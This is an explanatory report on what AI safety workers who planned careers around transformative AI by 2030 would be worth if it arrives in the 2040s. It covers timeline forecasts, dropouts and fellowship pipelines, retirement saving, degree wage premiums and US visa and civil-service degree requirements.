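# What an AI safety workforce trained for short timelines is worth if transformative AI arrives decades late

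## What would it mean for transformative AI to arrive decades late, and how likely is that?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Some people in the field test models for deception or dangerous skills, some look for training methods that make models reliably do what people intend, and others work on laws and international agreements. Many who entered the field from about 2022 on expected AI to transform the world by about 2030, and planned their careers accordingly. Some left degree programs, many took short fellowships and urgent roles, and some put off ordinary life plans. Those choices make sense if transformative AI arrives by then, but they look less sensible if it arrives in the 2040s or later, when the same people will be in mid-career and will have had some twenty years in which the benefits of slower training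 could have outweighed the extra time it took.

### The terms, and the right comparison

Forecasters predict when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "human-level AI" or "superintelligence" will arrive, but they often mean different things by the same term. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), prefers a threshold that matters for planning, the point at which AI changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Events at that point are likely to disrupt any plan that has not yet produced results, so the work of a career needs to have its effect before then. Transformative AI is AI past that point. A person's timelines are their probability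 distribution over the year it arrives, and arrival is late if it comes in the 2040s or later.

The short-timeline cohort consists of the people who entered AI safety from about 2022 on and made career choices expecting transformative AI by about 2030. The fair comparison is with a patiently trained cohort, meaning the same people had they trained on the assumption that they had decades. An ideal workforce with finished doctorates, good mentors and no turnover would be the wrong standard, because almost any group of young professionals in a new field would fall short of it, mostly for reasons unrelated to timelines.

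A patient career also has drawbacks. Someone who spends six years on a doctorate does less for the field during those years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how plans should differ depending on when transformative AI arrives, argues that direct work aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI arrives later. It adds that people cannot put off all long-timeline work without losing something. The short-timeline cohort's loss, if there is one, is therefore the difference between what its members produce and what they would have produced in more patient careers. Nobody can observe that alternative, and some members might never have joined a field that did not look urgent, which counts in the cohort's favour.

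### Forecasts as of late 2026

Ord's distribution for transformative AI has its median in 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone's should have roughly that shape, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range. Many of them hold wide distributions, including those with a reputation for short timelines. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord presents it, the distribution peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030, but its 80% interval extends beyond 2050, and 24% of the probability falls after January 2037.

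The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

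That bar is hard to meet, because a single occupation that resisted automation would delay the date. AI could double the pace of research, or become able to take over, well before a majority of experts agreed that it met the bar for every desk job. An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows how much the wording matters. Its respondents in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but that all occupations would become fully automatable only by 2116. The Institute's panel also answered a question closer to Ord's threshold, about how AI will rank among technologies by 2040. On average, its experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank beside agriculture and an 11% chance that it will rank beside the rise of humans.

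The Forecasting Research Institute has warned against relying on its median expert. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and it had found the same error on three earlier benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too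 optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The record of underestimating benchmarks is a reason to move the panel's median date for transformative AI earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because that date also depends on what happens outside the benchmarks.

The newest forecasts give far shorter timelines. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Largely on that evidence, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's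 best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo co-wrote it, so his distribution as Ord described it is out of date.

The post was written in haste and allows for modelling errors, though it describes them as unlikely to overturn the conclusion. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the estimate concerns only one company. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the same team's model had put the probability of an acceleration this large at under 4%, which makes the evidence striking but also makes the model hard to trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought the direction was right and the size a little too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the probability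 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and he called any plan without a fallback for longer timelines a bad one. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already shortened his AGI forecast in October to two or three years, from five to ten in December 2025. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

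Forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's distribution shifted later between 2023 and early 2026, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for the automation of coding had since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in response to the METR news, and a change that large and quick can be reversed.

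None of these forecasters published the chance of late arrival as such, but rough values follow from their figures.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Implied chance that it has not happened before the 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of progress | somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord presents him, before November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | between 10% and 24% |
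| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI question | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every desk occupation | about 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, impact question | AI ranks with agriculture or higher | about 65% |

Multiplying the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 by its 25% chance of a date by 2039 gives a 20% chance of AGI before the 2040s, and the 80% is the remainder. Given the evidence from November, the two panel figures look too high. Kokotajlo's range is probably also too high for anyone who accepts METR's estimate and expects no political slowdown. A chance of between one in ten and one in three seems defensible, with the upper end for people who give significant weight to a slowdown or to unknown technical limits. This range is a judgement, not the output of a model. Even one in ten is a large chance for a delay that would last most of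 a young researcher's working life.

### Late does not mean weak

Even if transformative AI arrived decades late, the systems of late 2026 would still exist. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. Even so, AI would be very capable in any late-arrival world, and people who entered AI safety to deal with powerful systems would have them to deal with in every year until the 2040s.

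In such a world, AI has not gone on to become capable of takeover or to double the pace of science. Three things could delay this for decades, and each would affect the value of the cohort's knowledge differently.

### Three routes to a late date

Technical progress may stall. Hassabis, though optimistic, counts continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the problems still to solve. The August 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, allowed for shortages of training data and for limits that nobody has yet identified. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the forecast, thought its model was too confident and gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder would arrive after January 2035. Growth in training compute and research labour may also slow, as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) predicted.

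A stall that lasts into the 2040s would probably end with a new technical approach, which could make today's skills less valuable. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Someone who has spent a career learning how transformers represent information could face skill obsolescence, the loss of a skill's value because the technology has changed. The safety community might also lose money at the same time. Forethought describes a community made fairly rich by investments in frontier AI companies, and warns that those companies' valuations could crash in an AI winter, a long slump in progress and funding.

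Capable systems may instead spread slowly, without transforming society. For 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute experts gave the most weight, 35%, to the outcome in which AI is the technology of the century, comparable to electricity. In such a world, hospitals, banks and ministries rely on AI and need people to test it, secure it and write rules for it. Demand for the cohort's skills stays high for twenty years, and daily use keeps those skills fresh.

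Under Ord's definition, a system that could take over if misaligned is already transformative, even if it has few customers. Slow spread therefore leads to late arrival only if AI becomes useful nearly everywhere while remaining unable to seize power, and if faster AI research inside the companies fails to speed up the rest of science. METR's estimate makes that harder to believe but does not rule it out, since clinical trials and factory construction take time that better software cannot always save.

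Governments and laboratories may also slow development on purpose. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, has American and Chinese action delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. Even then, transformative AI would not strictly be late, because the scenario's economic model has world GDP growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, which is a civilisational change by any standard. Delaying transformative AI until the 2040s would require tighter limits, imposed earlier. The steps on record are much smaller. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* lists a second essay on pacing frontier development by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; OpenAI's decision to allow some form of embedded evaluators; and OpenAI's proposal to gauge progress by its models' measured skill at predicting text.

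A deliberate slowdown would make the short-timeline cohort's value harder to judge. Many of its members took urgent roles to bring about restraint. If restraint came, the late date would be partly their achievement, and it would be odd to treat it as proof that they had prepared for the wrong decade. Comparing them with the patiently trained cohort would also be harder, because the same people might not have been around to help win the delay if they had been in graduate school. If transformative AI came late because progress stalled or the technology spread slowly, the cohort would have had little effect on the date, and the comparison would hold.

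The most likely route to a late arrival depends on which forecasters are right. The AI Futures Project now states its dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If those forecasts are right about the technology, politics is almost the only thing that could delay transformative AI by decades. If the Institute's panel is closer to the truth, a stall in progress or slow adoption would be enough to delay it without political intervention.

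### What else would have changed by 2045

Forethought sketches a world in which companies or governments fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2045. The sketch is part of a comparison of the timelines on which effort does the most good, and Forethought judges that work against AI takeover probably does the most good on timelines of two to ten years. The self-described rough note is still the most specific description of a late world among current forecasts. In that world, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. One author puts the chance that the United States wins the race at 95% if the date is 2027 and at 50% if it is 2045. AI has long been part of ordinary economic life. The final acceleration is probably slower than it would have been in the 2020s, so people may have controlled, roughly human-level AI workers to help them through it.

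The most awkward change for the cohort is in its access to AI companies. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. These connections are part of their career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts, reputation and savings that let a person do more later. By 2045 other companies may lead, or a government, perhaps China's, may run the main project. Forethought expects the safety community's influence over AI projects to shrink as a result, and Ord fears that the long wait may also have discredited its warnings.

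The community may also be far larger. Forethought notes that the effective altruism movement, which has supplied many of the people in AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. It finds it "not implausible" that similar growth continues for another 10 to 20 years, though it notes that the movement could also fizzle or drift in its values. Over the 19 years to 2045, growth of 10% a year would give a sixfold increase, and 25% a nearly seventyfold one. Either way, the people who entered in the 2020s would be a small, senior minority, and much of their worth would depend on whether they could teach and lead the rest.

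## What did people give up or put off because they expected a crisis by 2030?

Only a handful of people have said publicly that they left university because they expected transformative AI by about 2030. More seem to have stayed enrolled but spent as little time as they could on their courses, or entered the field through a series of short fellowships and grants. The evidence is uneven, consisting of rough counts of the field's staff and fellowship places, one person's tally of departures in one city, and individual accounts, mostly from people who tend to explain their decisions online.

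### Leaving university, and half-leaving it

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she worried she might not live to graduate. According to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, she told Forbes she thought that the way companies are building AGI leads to human extinction in a large majority of scenarios, and that she had no plans to return to MIT. She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Her posts on the forum LessWrong include AI safety newsletters up to April 2026, so she was still in the field then.

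Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes an earlier case, that of Joshua Clymer, a second-year student of mathematics and computer science at Columbia University who took a gap year in the autumn of 2022. By the following spring he was at the Center for AI Safety, and he saw a high chance that AI would replace most jobs within 20 years, or by 2043. A late arrival would barely contradict that forecast, so his case shows that people can interrupt a degree because of AI without expecting a crisis by 2030.

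The closest thing to a count is an estimate by Nikola Jurković, who served in Harvard's AI safety club as a student. Shortly after graduating, he estimated that around ten Boston students had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years, and he expected many more to do so in the next few. This is one well-connected person's tally, and it doesn't separate students who quit for good from those on leave. Jurković also thought that more than 100 Boston students were considering work in AI safety. By his figures, fewer than one in ten had interrupted their studies, even in a student community he considered arguably the most successful of its kind. News reports can make the number seem larger because they also cover students who leave to join AI startups rather than to work in AI safety.

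Jurković reasoned that over a 40-year career, the knowledge from a hard course stays useful for decades, and that it makes sense to study broadly because nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will matter. He thought this changed if AI would automate his work by the end of the decade. In that case, as Landymore quotes him, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career." At 2,000 working hours a year, a 150-hour course takes about 0.2% of a 40-year career but 1.5% of a five-year one.

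He acted on the argument without leaving Harvard. He designed his own major because computer science and statistics had too many time-consuming requirements, and he estimated that this freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. He avoided demanding courses unless they were obviously useful, as linear algebra was. He later thought he had overdone this a little, because his work needed more advanced statistics than he knew. His median forecast for AGI was 20 years away when he started his degree and three years away in his final year, and it later rose to five.

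A reader of his account raised a different objection. If the field gains most from rare, outstanding work, a talented student might do better to spend half their time on obscure theory of uncertain relevance, which is more than a university would normally ask. Even a short career could then justify a lot of study. Whether it does depends on how much the student could achieve with steady, average work, which students are poorly placed to judge for themselves.

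Jurković would probably have dropped out by his third year if he had not been an international student who needed the degree to stay in the United States. When friends asked him whether they should drop out, he asked what they would do instead. He encouraged those who had a full-time role in AI safety to leave, but was hesitant when friends planned to study alone and look for work, because a student can keep applying without a gap in their résumé.

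A student in Atlanta, writing before the start of a second year, also considered dropping out and did not reach a decision. The student saw leaving university as a gradual process. Engagement had fallen from about 65% in the first semester to 40% in the second as work for an AI safety group took over, and was heading for 15%, or one class, in the third. The student therefore compared dropping out with staying enrolled and giving it very little attention, rather than with getting a full education. Short timelines were among the main reasons to leave, although the student admitted having no firm principled basis for believing in them. The reasons to stay were immaturity and the thought that one year of introductory courses is thin preparation for a very hard problem. One reader suggested switching to an easier major that needs about 15 hours a week and keeping the degree as insurance in case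 AI takes longer.

A count of dropouts would miss most of what this student stood to lose. It would also miss the organisers who, according to a colleague, treat a university AI safety group as a full-time job and do the bare minimum to stay enrolled. Judging from such accounts, far more people seem to have shortened or altered their education than abandoned it. They will still have degrees in 2045, but will have learned less in earning them than the patiently trained cohort.

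### Staff and fellowship places

The most cited figure for the size of the field comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400.

McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated staff numbers for each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He described the results as intuitive guesses, and they are probably too low. One reader noticed that his estimates for past years had risen when he revised them, and inferred that including technical researchers he had missed might raise the current figure by 50 to 100%. McAleese agreed that he could be undercounting Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where many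 staff may work on safety only some of the time. A list of organisations is also likely to leave out people who live on individual grants, who are some of the most relevant here.

The fellowship figure comes from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 announcement of a new program by Kairos, which runs training programs, and Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations. It projects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 across 20 research fellowships, from the part-time AI Safety Camp to Anthropic's own program. Seven more programs, for journalists, founders, policy staff and organisers, would add around 300. The research projection combines public and private information with extrapolation from data that end in late 2024.

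McAleese's 1,100 measures the amount of work going on at one moment, while the fellowship figure counts places over a whole year, so the two figures don't show that the field trains two people a year for every job it has. If every place were full-time and lasted 12 weeks, 2,250 places would keep only about 520 fellows at work at any one time. The true number is probably lower, because several programs are part-time. Someone who does two fellowships in a year also fills two places, so the number of people trained may be lower than 2,250.

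It would be fairer to compare new fellowship places with new posts. In McAleese's models, technical staff grow by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, which adds roughly 220 to 280 posts a year. Even if the true figure is twice that, there are several fellowship places for each new post. This ratio is not an unemployment rate, since people who leave their posts create vacancies, and some fellows return to a degree or join employers outside McAleese's list. But it suggests that many people will need another grant or fellowship before they find a permanent post.

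Neither figure measures the size of the short-timeline cohort, because neither source includes data on when people expected transformative AI. A fellowship can also suit someone with long-term plans, since it lets them test whether they like the work and often fits into a summer. Counting every fellow as someone who planned around a crisis by 2030 would greatly overstate the cohort's size.

There is some evidence that short timelines affected which roles people chose. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, which draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, describes a shortage of program managers, organisers and founders. It attributes the shortage partly to "short-timelines anxiety", the growth of research programs and the loss of some older entry routes. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract five or fewer.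 Judging by projected training places, the field trains seven or eight researchers for each person it trains for anything else. If people who entered in the 2020s have to lead a much larger field in 2045, they will have had little early practice in leadership. However, the same post argues that motivated junior people can learn the non-research roles fairly quickly.

### From the first course to the next application

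According to Kairos and Constellation, researchers usually go from BlueDot to ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and then to a junior research post. BlueDot offers online introductory courses that last from two hours to more than eight weeks, according to *Programs Directory*, a table that one person compiled. ARENA teaches engineering and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, for about five weeks in London. SPAR offers part-time, remote research with a mentor, which students can fit around coursework.

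MATS fellows do research full-time, each working on a project with a mentor during a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks. The program invites applicants whom traditional pipelines may overlook. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) describes a ten-week program that provides a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and housing, meals and travel. Ryan Kidd, answering on behalf of MATS, called it the largest AI safety research fellowship, with 100 fellows twice a year and plans for 120 in each of the summer and winter cohorts of 2026. Those two cohorts would make up about a tenth of all the research places projected for that year.

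The main phase is too short for most research projects, so fellows apply to continue. According to *Applying to MATS*, about 75% go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and the extension accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. MATS's *Summer 2025* puts the extension acceptance rate at roughly 80% in recent cohorts. Together, these figures imply that more than nine in ten fellows apply. Completing both phases takes about 9 to 15 months, a small fraction of the time a doctorate takes.

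After the MATS fellowship, the next step is often a grant. Around 2024, 63% of past fellows had applied for funding as independent researchers immediately after the program. At that time, fellows who wanted to continue into the program's extension usually had to win outside money first, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two funders of AI safety work. MATS now pays for the extension, which postpones the search for money by up to a year. An independent researcher on a grant has no employer and usually only a few months of income, so they soon have to apply again.

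Those applications take time. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* describes the process for a research fellowship in London. The main form takes most people less than an hour, and each mentor's section takes another 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted applicants then record a video interview, complete a work task and have a personal interview. The organisers had already shortened the form after working out how much time applicants spent on it. AI companies have added their own short-term positions. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers that runs for just under five months, from September 2026 to February 2027.

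Few people do a series of fellowships one after another. Of 647 participants across nine of the more advanced fellowships, about 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did another afterwards, though some took part recently enough that they may yet do another. These figures don't measure how many people stay in the field, which depends on more than the number of fellowships.

The path has also become less short-term. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes a four-month extension after a ten-week program. The extension now lasts up to a year, and Kidd mentioned plans for a residency of one to two years. The cohort is therefore not necessarily limited to a series of three-month posts, although even two years is well short of the training people could get in a career that wasn't planned around short timelines.

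### Savings, moves and children

Retirement saving is the best-documented life plan that people changed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was not putting money into his 401(k), a workplace retirement account, when Marketplace profiled him in 2023. He was in his late twenties and wanted to be financially prepared for a disaster such as an armed conflict involving AI, so he may well have been saving in another form. The title of one forum essay, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, makes a similar claim, but it is one person's remark about one employer.

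Other people changed less. In the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person was still saving for retirement but was also spending more on quality of life, throwing more parties and moving into AI work. A commenter in *Rational retirement plans* listed several futures in which retirement savings would be useless, but kept saving, mainly for a sense of normalcy.

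Expecting AGI soon can be a reason to save either less or more. One argument in *How much money should we be saving for retirement* is that people more than ten years from retirement need not save for it. Another is that stock prices do not yet reflect an early arrival of AGI, so anyone who expects one should save more than usual and invest the savings in AI companies. Nobody has shown which view most people in the field act on, and a few forum comments are not enough evidence to tell.

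Someone who skips retirement contributions of $10,000 a year for five years and spends the money will have about $147,000 less after another 20 years, assuming a 5% return after inflation. In the United States, even people who doubt that they will ever retire can avoid much of this loss by using a Roth account, which holds savings on which the owner has already paid tax. One participant in the discussion of shorter timelines pointed out that a Roth account allows early withdrawals, so it should be at least as good as an ordinary taxable account.

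The evidence on moves to the San Francisco Bay Area comes from first-person accounts. The student in Atlanta gave distance from Berkeley and Washington as a reason to drop out. A participant in Constellation's summer 2026 residency knew people who had left stable careers or moved across the country for AI safety. In the Bay Area they could work, live and spend their weekends almost entirely with others in the field. The participant mostly liked this, but had also seen moves that did not work for a partner and old friendships that became harder to keep. One resident who had been close to a major life change burned out and returned towards a more conventional path.

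There seems to be no survey or detailed first-person account showing that the cohort is putting off children because of timelines, though people sometimes assume it is. It may be happening, but many of the people concerned are in their twenties, so it would be hard to distinguish from the usual delay among graduates their age.

### What people can still undo

A leave of absence is the easiest of these choices to reverse. Harvard treats leave as ordinary, according to Harvard College's *Putting Harvard on Hold*, in which a student describes taking it for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who takes leave for a fellowship keeps their place and can return if the forecast changes or the work disappoints them. But the option to return only helps people who would use it, and Blair had no plans to. Returning also gets harder with age, as people start paying rent, settle down with partners and form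 habits that do not fit undergraduate life. If they never return, how much the missing degree limits them depends on the careers they want later.

Some opportunities expire even for people who return. Large employers recruit students in their third and fourth years, and those who are away then may find it harder to get in later. The risk is greater for international students, because leaving university can also mean leaving the country. A student who skipped a statistics course can still learn the subject at 35, though probably with less time and no teacher.

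People cannot get back the savings and years they spent. One recent graduate in Canada was living on savings while applying for fellowships. The graduate had considered leaving university for AI safety but finished the degree, partly because their family would not have understood the decision to leave. If an application succeeds, the savings will have paid for a way into the field. If none does, the graduate will have spent the money but will still have a degree, which a dropout in the same position would not.

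## What does an unfinished degree cost over a twenty-year career?

Someone who leaves university at 20 for a job in AI safety may lose little pay over the next twenty years. The bigger risk is that at 40 they will want a job, visa or doctoral place that requires a degree. That risk hardly matters if transformative AI arrives by 2030, because at 25 they would still be too young for a senior job such as running a government agency.

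A degree provides learning, a signal to employers and formal permission to do certain things, and these last for different lengths of time. People who leave early keep what they have learned and can study the rest later, and some of the technical content would have gone out of date anyway. A degree shows employers who have never worked with an applicant that the person was admitted to a university and finished. The signal matters less once an employer has seen the person's work, but it matters again whenever they apply to strangers. Formal permission matters throughout a career because rules that require a degree apply at any age, although experience can sometimes satisfy them.

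### How much finishing adds to pay

Economists call the extra pay from completing a degree the sheepskin effect, after the material of old diplomas. To estimate it, they compare people who studied for the same number of years, using an equation of this form:

ln(wage) = a + b × years of study + c × degree + effects of experience and background

Here b is the gain from each year of study and c is the gain from the degree itself, which includes anything that only the complete course teaches.

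Ferrer and Riddell (2001), in *Sheepskin Effects and the Returns to Education*, reviewed the American research and found that a bachelor's degree adds between 9% and 28% to pay. In their own study of about 150,000 full-time workers in Canada, the figure was above 20%. Much of the American range comes from differences in data. Early researchers knew only how long people had studied and assumed that 16 years meant a degree. Jaeger and Page (1996), in *Degrees Matter*, matched people's answers to two versions of a government survey, one asking about years of study and the other about degrees. With the better data, the estimate for white men rose from 12% to 28%.

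Researchers disagree about how much the degree itself adds to pay. *Labor Market Returns to Two- and Four-Year Colleges* (Kane and Rouse, 1995) used the university transcripts of people who left high school in 1972. Each year of credits raised pay by roughly 5%, and graduates did not earn significantly more than people with similar credits and no degree. But Ferrer and Riddell report that the same study found a 24% effect for men's bachelor's degrees, so it is weak evidence that the degree adds nothing. At the other extreme, Econlib (2013) published a calculation in which a year of study added 2.2% to pay and people with a four-year degree earned 45.7% more than high school graduates. Its author called this far more extreme than any other result he could recall.

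All these comparisons depend on graduates and leavers being otherwise alike. Flores-Lagunes and Light (2010) found evidence that they are not in *Interpreting Degree Effects in the Returns to Education*. The most able graduates tend to finish fastest, while the most able leavers tend to stay longest. Matching people on years of study can therefore pair a slow graduate with an unusually able leaver, or a fast graduate with a less able one.

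Ohio provides a better test, because its public universities dismiss students whose grades stay below an exact cutoff. *The Returns to College Persistence for Marginal Students* (Ost, Pan and Webber, 2016) compares students just below the cutoff with students just above it at 13 universities. The two groups had similar backgrounds and earlier earnings, but those just below completed about 0.2 fewer years of study and were about 10 percentage points less likely to graduate. Seven to twelve years after first enrolling, they earned roughly 5% less per week. The cutoff changed the education of only some of these students, so those affected lost much more. The paper estimates their loss at nearly 25% of earnings for each lost year of study.

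Ost and colleagues also tried to separate the value of the degree from the value of the years of study. A student dismissed in the fourth year loses the degree but has done most of the study, while a student dismissed in the second year loses the degree and much of the study too. Their best estimate was that the degree raises earnings by about 36% and each year of study by little more than 1%, but the margins of error were too wide for a firm conclusion. If the pattern is right, the last year before graduation is the most expensive one to skip. The version published in 2018 adds that dismissal raised earnings at first, and that students who stayed recovered the cost of staying within eight years.

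A grade or diploma that reflects no extra learning may not raise earnings for long. *Assessments in Education* (2022), a review of research on grades and exams, describes a study of students whose grades rose for reasons unrelated to their ability. They earned more in their first years after graduating, but the advantage disappeared within two to four years. Once employers have seen someone work, they have little use for that person's grades, and the same is probably true of a diploma.

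The loss over a career depends heavily on how long the degree premium lasts. Suppose a student leaves with two years to go, earns $80,000 in each of those years, and then earns $100,000 a year from 22 to 40. If a degree would have added 9% for all 18 years, the student loses $162,000, almost the same as the $160,000 gained by starting early. At 28%, the loss is $504,000. If the premium lasts only four years, the loss is between $36,000 and $112,000, which is less than the early earnings. These figures assume that the student learns as much in two years of work as in two years of study. They also leave out tuition, and including it would favour leaving.

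### Why the averages may not fit

Few people in these studies resemble a student who leaves MIT for a job in AI safety. The Ohio students were close to failing. Many others leave American universities because of money, family or grades, and have no good job waiting.

Even ordinary leavers benefit from their time at university. *The Value of an Incomplete Degree* (Giani, Attewell and Walling, 2019) followed more than 200,000 people who finished high school in Texas in 2000. Fifteen years later, those who had gone to college without finishing were considerably more likely to have a job than those who never enrolled, and tended to earn significantly more, though they did less well than graduates. One possible reason is that employers treat some college as a good sign. Admission to a very selective university is a much stronger sign, and someone who leaves with a job offer can explain why they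 left. The paper also cites Brand and Xie, who argued that people from advantaged backgrounds can fall back on other resources if they lack a degree.

For these reasons, the usual estimates probably overstate how much pay a student at a selective university loses by leaving. But pay is a poor measure of what the short-timeline cohort cares about. An engineer who stays at an AI company because no ministry will hire them without a degree looks successful in earnings data, even if they could have done far more good in the ministry. An average also combines jobs where a degree helps a little with jobs that require one.

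### Posts and visas that require a degree

Formal degree requirements are strictest for work visas, scientific posts in government and academic careers. The table shows the usual requirements in the United States.

| Post or status | Usual degree requirement | Way in without one |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B work visa | Bachelor's in a field directly related to the job | Enough relevant experience, or another visa |
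| Federal scientific and professional posts | Bachelor's with specified courses, for many posts | A post whose standard accepts experience |
| Top career and political posts in government | Usually none | No formal barrier, but most rivals have degrees |
| Doctoral study | Bachelor's | Rare exceptions |
| Permanent faculty post at a research university | Doctorate, by custom in most fields | Research in industry, or a teaching post for practitioners |

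The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled professionals. Under the current rule, quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the job must require at least a bachelor's degree "in a directly related specific specialty, or its equivalent". Since January 2025, employers may accept several fields of study as long as each is directly related to the work, according to BAL's *DHS Issues Final Rule Modernizing H-1B Visa Program*. The words "or its equivalent" help older applicants, because American immigration rules have long let three years of specialised work replace one missing year of university if experts recognise the person's work. Someone who left after two years would therefore need about six years of experience, which they could realistically have by 30 but not by 20.

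Meeting the degree rule doesn't guarantee a visa. The annual cap is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule Effective Feb. 27, 2026*. *H-1B Visa Program Rules (as of January 2026)* (2026) lists two further changes: a $100,000 fee on certain new petitions from September 2025, and a selection process that has favoured higher wages since February 2026. The wage rule helps a well-paid engineer at an AI company more than a junior researcher at a small non-profit. The rules have changed three times in about 13 months, so nobody can predict what they will be in 2045, but a foreign student who leaves a degree now has to deal with the present ones. If they cannot stay in the country, they also lose the years of residence that might have led to citizenship, which most federal jobs require.

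Citizens without a degree can still qualify for many government jobs. American law generally bars federal agencies from requiring a degree for career civil-service jobs, except for scientific, technical and professional posts whose duties require one. Under long-standing federal standards, a computer scientist needs a bachelor's degree, but an information technology manager can qualify through experience. Candidates for the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the career civil service, are chosen mainly for their leadership experience and face no general degree requirement.

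These rules matter more if transformative AI arrives late, because people usually reach senior posts in their forties and fifties. By 2045, the cohort will be old enough to run agencies, advise ministers and chair university departments. But some of the barriers apply much earlier in a career. Someone who could not enter an agency as a scientist at 27 will have no record there when seeking a senior post at 40, even if that post doesn't require a degree.

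### How many people go back

Going back to university removes most of these barriers, but few people do it in any given year. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Some College, No Credential Student Outcomes* (2026) counts 37.8 million working-age Americans who have attended college but have no degree or certificate. In the 2024–25 academic year, 2.7% of them re-enrolled. Of those who had returned a year earlier, 14.7% earned a first credential within two years, sometimes a certificate or a two-year degree.

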